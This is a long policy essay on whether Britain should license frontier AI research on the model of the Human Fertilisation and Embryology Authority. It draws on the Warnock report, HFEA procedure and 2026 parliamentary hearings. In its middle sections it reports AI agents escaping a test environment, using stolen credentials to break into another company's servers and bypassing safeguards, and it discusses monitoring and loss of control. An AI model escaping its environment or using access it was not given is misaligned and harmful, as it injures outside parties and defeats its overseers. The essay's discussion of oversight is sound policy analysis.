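# Should advanced AI research have a regulator like the UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority?

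## The embryo research regulator and the proposal to copy it for AI

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) is the statutory regulator of fertility treatment and human embryo research in the United Kingdom. Since 1991, scientists in the UK have needed its permission for each research project that uses human embryos, and its inspectors visit their laboratories. Artificial intelligence (AI) research has no equivalent regulator, so a company in the UK may build and study the most powerful AI model it can afford without first asking for permission. Some politicians and policy thinkers want to set up a body for AI modelled on the HFEA.

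### From the first IVF birth to the HFEA

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means fertilising an egg in the laboratory and transferring the resulting embryo to the womb. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived this way, was born in Oldham in July 1978. The technique gave hope to infertile couples. It also meant that human embryos could now exist in a dish with no prospect of birth, because nobody intended to transfer them.

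In July 1982 the government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its sixteen members included doctors, lawyers, social workers, a professor of theology and the director of a laboratory that studied mammalian development. The committee's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) described a public that felt pride in the achievement and pleasure at the relief of infertility, but also unease at a science that seemed to advance without control. The recommendation the committee called by far the most urgent was to create a statutory body, independent of government, health authorities and research institutions, to license and monitor both infertility treatment and embryo research. The committee wrote that none of its other recommendations could have any practical impact until such a body existed.

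Parliament took six years after the Warnock committee's 1984 report to create an embryo research regulator. It passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 (the 1990 Act), and the HFEA began work the following year. The HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026), a briefing for peers, describes it as the first regulator of its kind in the world. The legal scholar Horsey (2017), in *Warnock Report (1984)*, credits the committee with making permissive regulation possible in the UK and beyond. This is relevant to the AI debate, where people tend to assume that a regulator would slow research down.

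Most of the HFEA's work today concerns patients. In 2024, 64,000 people went through more than 100,000 cycles of treatment and freezing at licensed clinics, according to the HFEA's *Fertility treatment 2024 trends and figures*. Research is a much smaller part of its work. The HFEA's *The fertility sector 2024/25* (2025) lists 141 licensed establishments, of which 107 offered treatment, 15 only stored eggs, sperm or embryos, and 19 held licences for research. The authority also publishes a code of practice, keeps a register of donors, treatments and the children born from them, investigates serious incidents, and advises the health secretary on new developments. It had 88 staff and a board of 14 at the end of March 2026, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025-2026* (2026). The Department of Health and Social Care sponsors it as an arm's-length body, which means it is separate from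 the department and has some independence in how it operates. Research regulation, the part of the HFEA that would serve as a model for AI, is therefore one function of a small organisation and covers only a few laboratories.

### A special status that still permits research

The 1990 Act rests on a moral compromise, which the Warnock Committee reached by asking how it is right to treat a human embryo, rather than when human life or personhood begins. Many people wanted an answer to the second question, but the committee thought that it only looked like a question of fact and that any answer would mix facts with moral judgements.

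The evidence it received covered a wide range of views. Some witnesses held that an embryo has the same status as a child or an adult because it has the potential to become one. They considered embryo research wrong whatever its benefits, as harmful research on a child would be, and also objected that an embryo cannot consent. Others saw no reason to protect an embryo, which they considered a collection of cells with no potential unless it implants in a womb. Supporters of research more often took a position in between, that the embryo deserves more respect than a laboratory animal but that this respect is not absolute and can be weighed against the benefits of the work.

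The committee built on the middle position. Its members agreed that the human embryo should have a special status and some legal protection, and that nobody should use human embryos where animals or some other means could serve the purpose. The majority held that Parliament could allow exceptions to this protection. They reasoned that infertility treatment had depended on embryo research and would continue to do so, so the research should go on, but only under licence and within a fixed period of development (the later 14-day rule). Unlicensed use of an embryo would be a crime.

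Seven of the Warnock committee's sixteen members signed a dissent from some part of the settlement on research. Three opposed all research on human embryos, and the other four accepted research on embryos left over from treatment but thought it wrong to create embryos for research. The settlement has nonetheless lasted for more than three decades. Peter Thompson, in *The Embryo and the Regulator*, a speech he gave as the HFEA's chief executive, called it Warnock's "essential bargain", under which scientists and clinicians may do their work so long as the state regulates it tightly. He also noted that the words "special status" appear nowhere in the 1990 Act, although the word "embryo" appears roughly 300 times. The Act gives embryos that status through detailed rules on how people may create, store, test and study them.

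The committee justified its limits by arguing that people wanted some barriers that nobody may cross, and that even a perfect calculation of harms and benefits could not settle whether a procedure was right. Those who want limits on AI research mostly argue that it could endanger the public, which is a different kind of reason and may call for a different kind of rule.

### What frontier AI research consists of

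Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions or plan a task, whereas older AI tools each did one job. Work on a frontier model has four stages.

Engineers train a model by starting with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and running a program that alters them step by step until the model predicts its training data well. They then train it further on human judgements of its answers and on tasks whose results can be checked. A large training run uses specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers don't program the model's abilities by hand, so they learn what it can do largely by testing it.

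Developers therefore need to test their models. Staff and invited outsiders measure a model's skills, look for dangerous ones, such as breaking into computer systems, and try to defeat its safeguards. Testing may begin before training is finished, and it carries its own risks when the model can act on a computer network.

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model, before or without public release. Employees have the model write code and run experiments, including experiments that help build the next model. Outsiders may know nothing about this use.

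Releasing a model gives the public or paying customers access to it. A company that runs the model on its own machines can later restrict or withdraw it, but if the company publishes the weights, which makes the model "open-weight", it cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded.

An embryo laboratory works on something physical in a known place, and its scientists must let an embryo perish when they have finished with it. It is harder to say where AI research ends, because a model can go from experiment to working tool to commercial product without changing.

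Few organisations can afford this work. In October 2026 MPs questioned representatives of four of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind), according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). All four are American or American-owned, though Google DeepMind is based in London. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* reports an interview in which Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, said that the United States reaches the frontier first and China follows after some delay.

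The risks from AI can begin before a model is released. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the report that followed its October hearing, the Commons committee noted that AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of test environments, entered government systems and bypassed safeguards. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, describes existing UK laws as applying mostly when somebody puts an AI system to use, so that responsibility falls on users more than on designers. No UK regulator has the power to test a model before release or to forbid its release.

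### Testing by agreement

The UK has a public body with the skills to examine frontier models. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025, tests models before and after release. The OECD describes it as the world's first government-backed AI safety body and the model for similar institutes in the United States, Japan, Canada and elsewhere. AISI's researchers look for weaknesses in developers' safeguards, report them so that developers can fix them, and use their findings to inform governments about the risks.

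The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights states that the institute has no statutory power. A developer that declined to share a model would break no law. If the institute found a model dangerous, it could tell the company and the government, but the company would still decide whether to go ahead.

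Ministers have so far kept to this arrangement. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing without ruling out legislation, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported. Later in the year the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The government has no powers to compel them. Reynolds has defended this, telling the BBC that Britain might lose access to the models altogether if it forced developers to submit to tests.

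### The proposal

Under an HFEA-style scheme, Parliament would write limits on frontier AI research into law and create a public body, independent of ministers and developers, to apply them. A developer would need a licence from that body before starting a project covered by the law, and would have to follow the licence's conditions and admit inspectors. The body could refuse, suspend or revoke a licence.

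A regulator need not work this way. The Commons committee has recommended a new statutory regulator, separate from AISI, with powers to demand independent checks on safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. A power to pause training lets an official interrupt work that a company has begun on its own authority, whereas under a research licensing system the work is unlawful until somebody outside the company has agreed to it. The developer then has to make the case for the work and bear the consequences of any delay.

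### An inquiry and a regulator do different jobs

The Warnock committee and the HFEA had different jobs, though admirers of the British approach to embryos often speak of them as if they were one thing. The committee was a temporary inquiry. Ministers asked it what policies and safeguards the country should adopt, and it took evidence for two years, reported and had no further role. It never licensed a laboratory and had no power to close one. The HFEA is a permanent body that applies its legal powers to particular cases. By law, every project that uses human embryos needs its own licence (HFEA, 2011), so a laboratory with permission for one line of work must apply again before starting another. In a routine decision on 7 July 2026, an HFEA panel renewed a research licence at a centre in Coventry for three years (HFEA, *Latest decisions on clinics*). The panel did not have to decide whether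 embryo research is acceptable, because Parliament had already decided that.

The Warnock committee's members disagreed over whether scientists should be allowed to create embryos purely for research, but they agreed that the question was too important to leave to the licensing body's discretion and that legislation should settle it. They also gave the regulator an advisory role, which the HFEA's board has used, for example, to recommend a longer time limit on embryo research. But Thompson, who set out the board's reasons, said explicitly that the decision belongs to government and ultimately to Parliament.

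Inquiries are also still needed once a regulator exists, because science and opinion change and the question of what to allow comes up again. In *Ethics, embryos and evidence*, Hammond Browning (2015) called for a new Warnock-style committee more than twenty years after the HFEA opened. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that studies the ethics of medicine and biology, has been reviewing the 14-day rule with the help of a citizens' summit of more than 100 people.

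The UK has had a parliamentary inquiry into AI but nothing like the Warnock committee. The Commons committee, made up of eleven MPs, opened its hearings on 13 October 2026 and published its report on 18 November. The report is useful because it lists gaps in the law and sets out a plan for filling them, but it is the product of only five weeks of work by politicians. Its view of the division of labour is still similar to Warnock's. According to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, ministers answerable to Parliament would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result.

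An AI regulator set up without that prior decision would have no agreed grounds for refusing licences, so it would have to make the country's AI policy one application at a time. An inquiry alone would produce a respected report that companies were free to ignore.

### What has to be settled

The case for using the HFEA as a model for AI depends first on whether the public needs independent scrutiny of this research, or whether the developers' own checks and AISI's voluntary tests are enough. If the public does need it, the case also depends largely on how the HFEA handles applications in practice, and on whether anyone can set a limit for AI as clear as the one for embryo research, which is a number of days. Lawmakers would have to say which projects need a licence and at which of the four stages. Inspectors would need to understand work that changes within months, and the regulator would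 need members and funding that do not leave it dependent on the companies it oversees.

Companies oppose such a regulator because they fear delay and losing ground to competitors abroad. Some researchers object that requiring advance permission violates free inquiry or obstructs discoveries that would save lives. Both objections are stronger because most of the laboratories that an AI regulator would want to inspect are outside Britain. The Warnock Committee saw the attraction of a common international approach but made recommendations for the United Kingdom alone, since countries differed in their laws and traditions and had reached different stages. It could do so because the laboratories it had in mind were in Britain.

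## The case for independent public scrutiny of AI research

People in Britain have compared AI with embryo research for at least ten years. Most admired the Warnock committee and asked for something like it, but few asked for anything like the HFEA. They talked mainly about ethics and public trust. The worry that AI companies have too much at stake to judge their own research is also old, but much of the evidence for it dates from the summer and autumn of 2026.

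### Who has made the comparison, and what they wanted

Mulgan's *A machine intelligence commission for the UK* argued for a new public institution that could "interrogate, inspect and influence" the development of algorithms and machine learning. The paper grew out of a talk he gave in London in February 2016, when he ran the innovation foundation Nesta. He cited human fertilisation, biotechnology and energy as fields that showed how to earn public trust and grow new industries, and genetically modified crops and personal health data as fields where a lack of trust had held back progress. His commission is closer to a regulator than the other proposals described here, because a body that inspects companies needs some authority over them. But the three powers he listed do not include the HFEA's main one, which is to refuse permission.

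That autumn, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) proposed a different kind of body, a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence that would identify principles for developing and using AI, advise the government and foster public dialogue. The committee's acting chair, Tania Mathias, compared this to the Warnock committee, according to Alphr's *Government not ready for the impact of artificial intelligence, MPs claim*. The comparison is loose, because the MPs wanted a permanent adviser rather than a regulator. Mathias said it was too soon for rules covering the whole sector, though she thought scrutiny of the ethical and legal consequences should begin at once. Her view of the timing made sense given the technology of the time. The committee's example of advanced AI was AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that could only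 play the board game Go and had just beaten a champion at it.

In *AI Needs You* (2024), Verity Harding, a former head of public policy at DeepMind, argues that the disputes over IVF and embryo research in the 1970s and 1980s anticipated many of the ethical and technical issues that AI now raises. She praises Mary Warnock for drawing clear moral lines and finding practical ways to regulate, and she thinks this clarity encouraged investment. Because she admires Warnock's committee and the settlement that followed, her example supports an inquiry that leads to legislation more directly than it supports a particular design of regulator.

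A different Harding, the Conservative peer Baroness Harding of Winscombe, raised the idea in the House of Lords on 8 January 2026, in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). She was speaking about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. She said she understood the resistance to legislation and the fear that technologists would go elsewhere. But she thought the country had to ask whether it should do something as well as whether it could, and that Warnock had answered that question for embryos. She said AISI was doing good scientific work on what models currently do but was not asking what they should do. She wanted ethicists, philosophers and social scientists to build a social and moral framework first and a legal one after that.

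Baroness Harding asked for an inquiry again later in the month, this time proposing a commission on ethical frameworks for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost everything. According to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate*, the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that AISI, a testing institute, looked at the science and implications of AI, collaborated with other research institutes and published its findings. The minister did not take up the request for a commission.

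### Harm before release

A regulator of research, rather than products, makes sense only if the research itself can hurt somebody. The clearest example so far comes from July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software, and took information they needed for a task, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Rules that applied only when a company released a model to the public would not have covered the test where this began.

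Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives repeated this account, from *The New York Times*, in a letter to OpenAI dated 29 October. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lawmakers also complained about an earlier reply from the company, which had not mentioned the warnings.

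A model can also do harm before release if it is stolen. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told the US Senate in 2024 that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, as The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years* reported. A model stolen in 2026 would be far more capable. Anthropic's representative told MPs in October that the company's Mythos model had been finding tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities a month.

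The most serious version of the argument concerns internal deployment. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026, thinks that AI systems could soon take over AI research entirely, with each generation helping to build a better one. Six months of this might bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented nearly ten years ago. Raj quotes him in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* as expecting that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without better safety methods. Prime Minister Burnham has voiced a milder form of this concern. According to 10 Downing Street, he said after talking to AISI and the heads of AI companies that development with little or no human involvement might be close.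 If that is right, the most dangerous period could occur entirely inside a company, while it has no new product on sale.

These are forecasts, and Christiano accepts that the evidence for rapid acceleration is uncertain. The harm recorded so far consists of computer break-ins. Informed people disagree widely about how bad things could get. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* quotes a letter in which Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, noted that others suspect the companies of hyping their products before selling shares. Some of the dangers that most trouble officials arise mainly when outsiders get hold of a model. The head of MI5 said in October that the misuse he weighed most heavily was in biological weapons, and that it had not yet happened. Controls on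 release would do much to reduce such dangers, provided nobody steals the model first.

Even on a cautious reading, the premise is stronger for frontier AI than it was for embryos. The Warnock committee wanted to protect the embryo, and a badly run embryo laboratory didn't endanger people outside it. OpenAI's experiment harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in it. But the premise doesn't justify scrutiny of AI research in general. A university group that trains a small model to read X-rays poses no comparable risk, and nothing in the 2026 evidence suggests otherwise.

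### The conflict of interest

The companies that build frontier models decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to test, use or sell, and they gain from deciding that it is. This can bias their decisions even if everyone involved is honest, because test results are often ambiguous. A manager whose bonus and reputation depend on a launch has reason to interpret unclear results as evidence of safety, and so does a researcher who owns no shares but believes the model will cure diseases.

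The Joint Committee on Human Rights asked Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who studies AI, whether big technology companies could be trusted to regulate themselves. He said no. He thought the vast majority of people he spoke to in the industry wanted to do good, but that businesses exist to grow and make money, and do not necessarily want to regulate themselves in a useful way.

Four former employees of AI companies appeared before the Commons business committee on 13 October 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI over safety, called the industry's tolerance of risk "catastrophically high". He said he had felt pressure to soften his language in public, and that OpenAI had stopped some internal research and forecasts from being published. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, described resistance inside the company to calling its technology dangerous. Koopman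 (2026), in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*, also reports Adler's caveat that he left in late 2024 and that the culture may have changed since. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee concluded in its November report that contracts and money can discourage staff from raising concerns.

In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind made similar complaints in an open letter, which Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024) describes. They wrote that the companies had "strong financial incentives" to avoid effective oversight, and that broad confidentiality agreements stopped staff from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies themselves. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protection covers reports of illegal activity, while much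 of what worried them was legal. At the Senate hearing where Saunders spoke, Margaret Mitchell, who had worked on AI ethics at Google, said that employees who focus on safety and ethics are less likely to be promoted.

This testimony is limited because people who resign over safety are not a representative sample of the staff, and they know little about what has happened since they left. The October hearing was not neutral either. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reports that the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, told *Wired* he had wanted the hearing to show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. But some of the criticism comes from people who still work in the industry. After the Hugging Face breach, more than a thousand staff of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development so that safety work could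 catch up.

The companies have a case too. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI told the MPs that his company had scrapped the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't refuse enough" and had not progressed enough with alignment (the work of making a model follow human intentions). He said this proved that OpenAI was not "racing to the bottom", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. Lord Booth-Smith, for Anthropic, said his company's safety processes were rigorous. Holding back a finished model costs money, so the GPT-6.1 decision is evidence that a developer can act against its own commercial interest. But outsiders can't tell from it how often companies release models despite similar concerns, or how bad a model has to be before a company holds it back.

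All the companies assured the MPs that they would not release an unsafe model, but each sets its own safety threshold and judges whether its own model meets it. Two developers could give the same assurance in good faith about models that carry very different risks. The developer with the stricter threshold would lose time to its rival.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. When two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal records of the breach, Korbak was the company's main technical contact for METR, which evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI.

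OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders said in a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an internal investigation had found a breach of trust beyond anything the researchers had disclosed. They also said that OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns, agreed with the three about keeping advanced models open to monitoring, and was about to sign contracts with outside safety assessors. The company told NPR that each researcher had broken the policies more than once, and that the problem extended beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator.

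The researchers say these reasons were pretexts. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that it objected to how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies passing on any intellectual property. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed this access for her work and had tried and failed to get the IT department to remove it. All three warned that their former colleagues would now be afraid to speak.

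A later *Wall Street Journal* investigation, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, added details that help both sides. OpenAI suspected the three of leaking the internal designs of its models, which are among its most valuable secrets. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to an outside safety researcher to disappear. That might reasonably worry a company, but disappearing messages don't prove a leak, and the researchers say they never received a written account of what they had mishandled. They had also been arguing inside OpenAI against possible new model designs that might be more capable but harder for people to understand or control.

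Nobody outside OpenAI can determine which account is right, because the company holds the evidence. It also investigated the alleged offence, made the decision and announced the findings. The decision may have been entirely justified, but staff now have to guess how much they can tell an outside evaluator without risking their jobs, and the evaluator can't know what they leave out. An independent body with a legal right to information would remove some of that guesswork, because employees would have a duty to answer its questions and would not have to rely on the company's goodwill.

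### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Even if the companies had no conflicts of interest and measured every risk correctly, somebody would still have to decide how much risk to accept in return for the benefits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told *Politico* in October 2026 that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology. That is a respectable position, and societies take the same view of cars and medicines. But it is a judgement about other people's safety, and expertise in machine learning gives nobody special authority to make it.

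At a New York City Council hearing soon afterwards, the speaker, Julie Menin, asked the companies to estimate the odds of the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said that she didn't know, and that a catastrophe would be unacceptable at odds of 1, 10 or 20 per cent, according to Dugan, in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. Her answer is hard to reconcile with carrying on as before, because some of the industry's own researchers put the risk inside that range or above it. At the same hearing, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, said he thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control to AI. If Dwyer's standard is right, a company has to show that the odds are well below 1 per cent before continuing, and nobody has shown that.

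Saunders said in his Senate testimony that if an organisation builds technology that puts everyone at significant risk, the public and the scientific community must help decide how to avoid or reduce that risk. His argument is about consent, because an accident would harm many people who own no shares in the company and never use its products.

The dispute over AI is mostly about facts, which weakens the parallel with the embryo debate. Witnesses to the Warnock committee often agreed about what happened in the laboratory but disagreed about whether it was wrong. Nearly everybody agrees that an AI catastrophe would be wrong, and they disagree mostly about how likely it is, which experts know more about than the public does. A citizens' panel can't work out the probability that an agent will escape from a test. But the experts don't agree on that probability either, so Parliament should decide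 how the country acts when it can't be sure and who carries the burden of proof. Those decisions don't by themselves require a licensing body, since Parliament could set limits and leave the courts or an existing regulator to enforce them.

### Whether scrutiny helps people adopt AI

Mulgan argued for a commission because he considered trust essential for the public to get the full benefit of new technologies. Ministers and companies now say much the same. In evidence published by UK Parliament, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a parliamentary committee that Britain would seize the opportunity of AI only if people adopted it with trust. Ginny Badanes of Microsoft said that people will not use a technology they don't trust and that strong but proportionate regulation would help, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. In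 a Lords debate in June 2026, a peer argued that growth and trust both required an AI bill in place of the government's voluntary approach (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

This is the weakest of the four premises. These speakers all assert a link between oversight and adoption, but none of them measured it. Millions of people in Britain took up AI tools while no regulator had the power to check a model before release. Mulgan's example of genetically modified crops also partly undermines his argument. British law already required official consent for releasing such crops when the public turned against them in the late 1990s, which suggests that a regulator does little for trust if people don't believe in it.

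Patients trust fertility clinics partly because the HFEA inspects them, but those inspections regulate a service rather than research. The Academy of Medical Sciences' *Response to the Wellcome Trust* names British oversight of mitochondrial replacement as a model of good practice for emerging fields, in a passage that also mentions AI. This example is also largely about treatment, since mitochondrial replacement is an IVF technique that uses a donor's egg to avoid passing on certain inherited diseases. A hospital or small business deciding whether to buy an AI product will want to know that somebody has tested it, but may not care whether the developer had a licence for its experiments two years earlier. Trust is therefore a better argument for regulating products than for regulating research, unless a laboratory accident is bad enough to turn people against the whole field.

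### Outside review or a licence

Most of the 2026 evidence points to a failure of self-scrutiny, and the obvious remedy is outside scrutiny. Outsiders already review the companies' work, but on terms that the companies set. In September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic has since offered METR's staff access similar to an employee's, except to the designs of its models. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share from a similar pilot. The companies have legitimate secrets to protect, but a reviewer who sees only what the company chooses to show can't give the public much assurance.

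AISI also cannot stop a release, as its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged to MPs in October. At the same hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to act if British agencies brought them evidence of danger. Duff Gordon said that OpenAI could halt a model's training or deployment, and Booth-Smith said that Anthropic would withdraw a model if the evidence was convincing. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* also reports their caveat that they don't always control a model that runs on another firm's machines. The promises are useful, but the company would decide whether the evidence was convincing, which brings back the conflict of interest that the review was meant to remove.

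The evidence supports giving an independent body a legal right to see models and records, and the power to order a halt. This goes further than voluntary review but falls short of licensing. Two of the companies have accepted the principle of binding rules, though neither called for licensing in the answers Infobae reported. Booth-Smith said the rules should be compulsory, and Duff Gordon wanted some compulsory elements, starting with incident reporting. Google DeepMind's representative preferred to talk about standards, and Meta's praised the UK's existing sector regulators.

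The best argument for going further is speed. An official with the power to halt an experiment can use it only after learning that something is wrong, and agents can break into another company's servers before anyone notices. A licence could have required OpenAI to monitor its agents properly before the July test began, as its own employees had asked. That might have made a large difference, because when OpenAI replayed the incident through its new monitors in October, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The replay was a favourable test, since the company already knew what it was looking for. A general legal duty to monitor such tests might have achieved the same result without an application or approval. A licence is better than a general duty only if the officials who grant it can spot a flaw in a particular plan that the developer has missed or ignored.

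Licensing would also help close the gap that staff identified in 2024. If the law required a licence and the licence required monitoring, testing without monitoring would be illegal, and an employee who reported it would be reporting a breach of the law. Any binding safety rule would have this effect, though, so this argument supports legislation in general more than licensing in particular.

On this evidence, prior permission looks justified only for experiments on the most capable models where a failure could spread outside the company before anybody could step in. Twenty US lawmakers have asked for something close to this from OpenAI. According to their letter, the company has paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and they want the pause to last until independent oversight is in place. If Parliament decided that some experiments were too dangerous to attempt,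 somebody would also have to check each plan against that limit before the work started.

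## How the HFEA licenses a research project

For each embryo research project, the HFEA has to decide whether the team needs to use human embryos in its laboratory to answer its research question.

### What the law forbids

Section 3 of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* bans anyone from creating, keeping or using a human embryo outside the body without a licence. The Act counts an egg in the process of fertilisation as an embryo, and the health secretary can widen the definition by regulations if developments in science or medicine make this necessary or desirable. Research on eggs or sperm alone needs no licence.

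The law bars the HFEA from licensing some experiments. A licence cannot authorise anyone to keep an embryo beyond the 14-day limit, place one in an animal, or use one in circumstances that regulations prohibit. No one may transfer an embryo to a woman if it has been used in research.

The criminal penalties follow the same division. A person who does something that no licence could have authorised faces up to ten years in prison, a fine or both. The maximum prison term is two years for doing something without a licence that the HFEA could have licensed. Only a court can impose these penalties. The HFEA itself can refuse, suspend or revoke a licence or attach conditions to it, according to a licensing summary published with the HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 21 January 2026* (2026). HFEA staff regret having no milder sanctions. When a centre performs poorly but not badly enough to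 lose its licence, the committee can do little more than order more frequent inspections and reports.

### What an applicant has to show

A research licence can authorise only work that the HFEA considers "necessary or desirable" for one of the eight purposes now listed in the 1990 Act. Four of these are to understand serious disease, congenital disease, miscarriage and the development of embryos. The other four are to develop treatments for serious disease, improve infertility treatment, improve contraception, and find ways of detecting genetic abnormalities before an embryo implants. Almost any serious work in embryology increases knowledge about the development of embryos, so the list mainly excludes uses outside medicine and biology, such as testing cosmetics.

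Under a stricter test, the HFEA must be satisfied that the research needs human embryos, which rules out a project that could get the same answer from mouse embryos or from cells grown in a dish. The test gives legal force to a principle the Warnock committee had agreed on. A comparable question for an AI developer would be whether it could learn the same thing from a smaller and less dangerous model.

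The HFEA's *Applying for a research licence* explains that before applying formally, researchers send in an enquiry form describing the project. HFEA staff then usually talk with them and advise them on how to meet the Licence Committee's requirements. The researchers must also get approval from a research ethics committee that is independent of the HFEA. Donors must consent to the use of their eggs, sperm or embryos in research.

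Each project needs a "person responsible", who answers for the laboratory's compliance with the law and must first complete an assessment of how well they understand it. This person submits the application and pays a fee of £500 to £750. The HFEA then sends the application to outside scientists for peer review, asking them whether the project falls within the 1990 Act, whether it requires human embryos, and whether it requires the number and types requested. If the reviews are satisfactory, inspectors visit the laboratory and go through the planned procedures with the team.

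The HFEA aims to process most applications within four months if it has all the information it needs. The committee considers applications only every other month, so an applicant who just misses a meeting may lose two months. That delay is tolerable in a field where a project can run for a decade or more, but it would be a much bigger problem for a company planning an AI training run of a few weeks.

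### Who decides

New research projects go to the Licence Committee, made up of seven members of the HFEA's board, which keeps the decision away from the staff who advised the applicant. More routine matters, including many renewals, go to the Executive Licensing Panel, a group of nine HFEA employees who sit three at a time.

A research licence lasts for at most three years. The holder can apply to renew it, but must satisfy the same tests as a new applicant. An applicant who faces refusal can make representations to the HFEA, then ask an appeals committee to reconsider, and finally go to the High Court on a point of law. Nobody made representations or appealed against any HFEA licensing decision in 2025, for research or treatment.

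### Editing genes at the Francis Crick Institute

In one of its best-known research decisions, the HFEA gave Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, permission in 2016 to edit the genes of human embryos. It was the first permission of this kind, although researchers had been able to apply since October 2009, according to the HFEA's *Genome editing* (2017). Parliament did not need to pass a special law when a powerful new editing technique arrived, because the general rules already covered it.

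Medical Xpress' *Britain allows first genetic modification of embryos* (2016) reported the decision as Britain's first licence of this kind. Formally it was a renewal, since the HFEA had licensed the project since 2005 and the current licence was due to expire in March 2016. The HFEA's *Licence Committee* (2016), which contains the minutes and inspection report, shows what Niakan asked for and how the HFEA dealt with the request.

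Niakan wanted to add CRISPR-Cas9 to the licence, an editing technique that uses a piece of RNA to guide an enzyme to cut DNA at a chosen place. The cell's attempt to repair the cut can disable a gene, which lets researchers watch how the embryo develops without it. Niakan's team had found several genes active in early human embryos but not in mouse embryos, and wanted to know whether human embryos need them. The team planned to refine the method in stem cells first and then start with a gene called OCT4. Mouse embryos that lack this gene fail to form the inner cells that grow into a fetus. Niakan also asked to add infertility treatment to the project's official purposes and to drop from its title the word "surplus", which described the embryos as left over from IVF.

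Two HFEA inspectors visited the laboratory on 20 October 2015 and judged the premises suitable and the records sound. They noticed that one incubator, in a room shared with other research groups, had no lock, and Niakan promised not to use it until it had one. Their only formal finding was that the project's ethics approval did not cover gene editing. The ethics committee had told her to wait for the HFEA's decision, but the HFEA required ethics approval at the time of application. After several discussions, the ethics committee dropped this condition and agreed on 11 December to consider her request. It gave itself 35 days, which ended the day after the Licence Committee's meeting.

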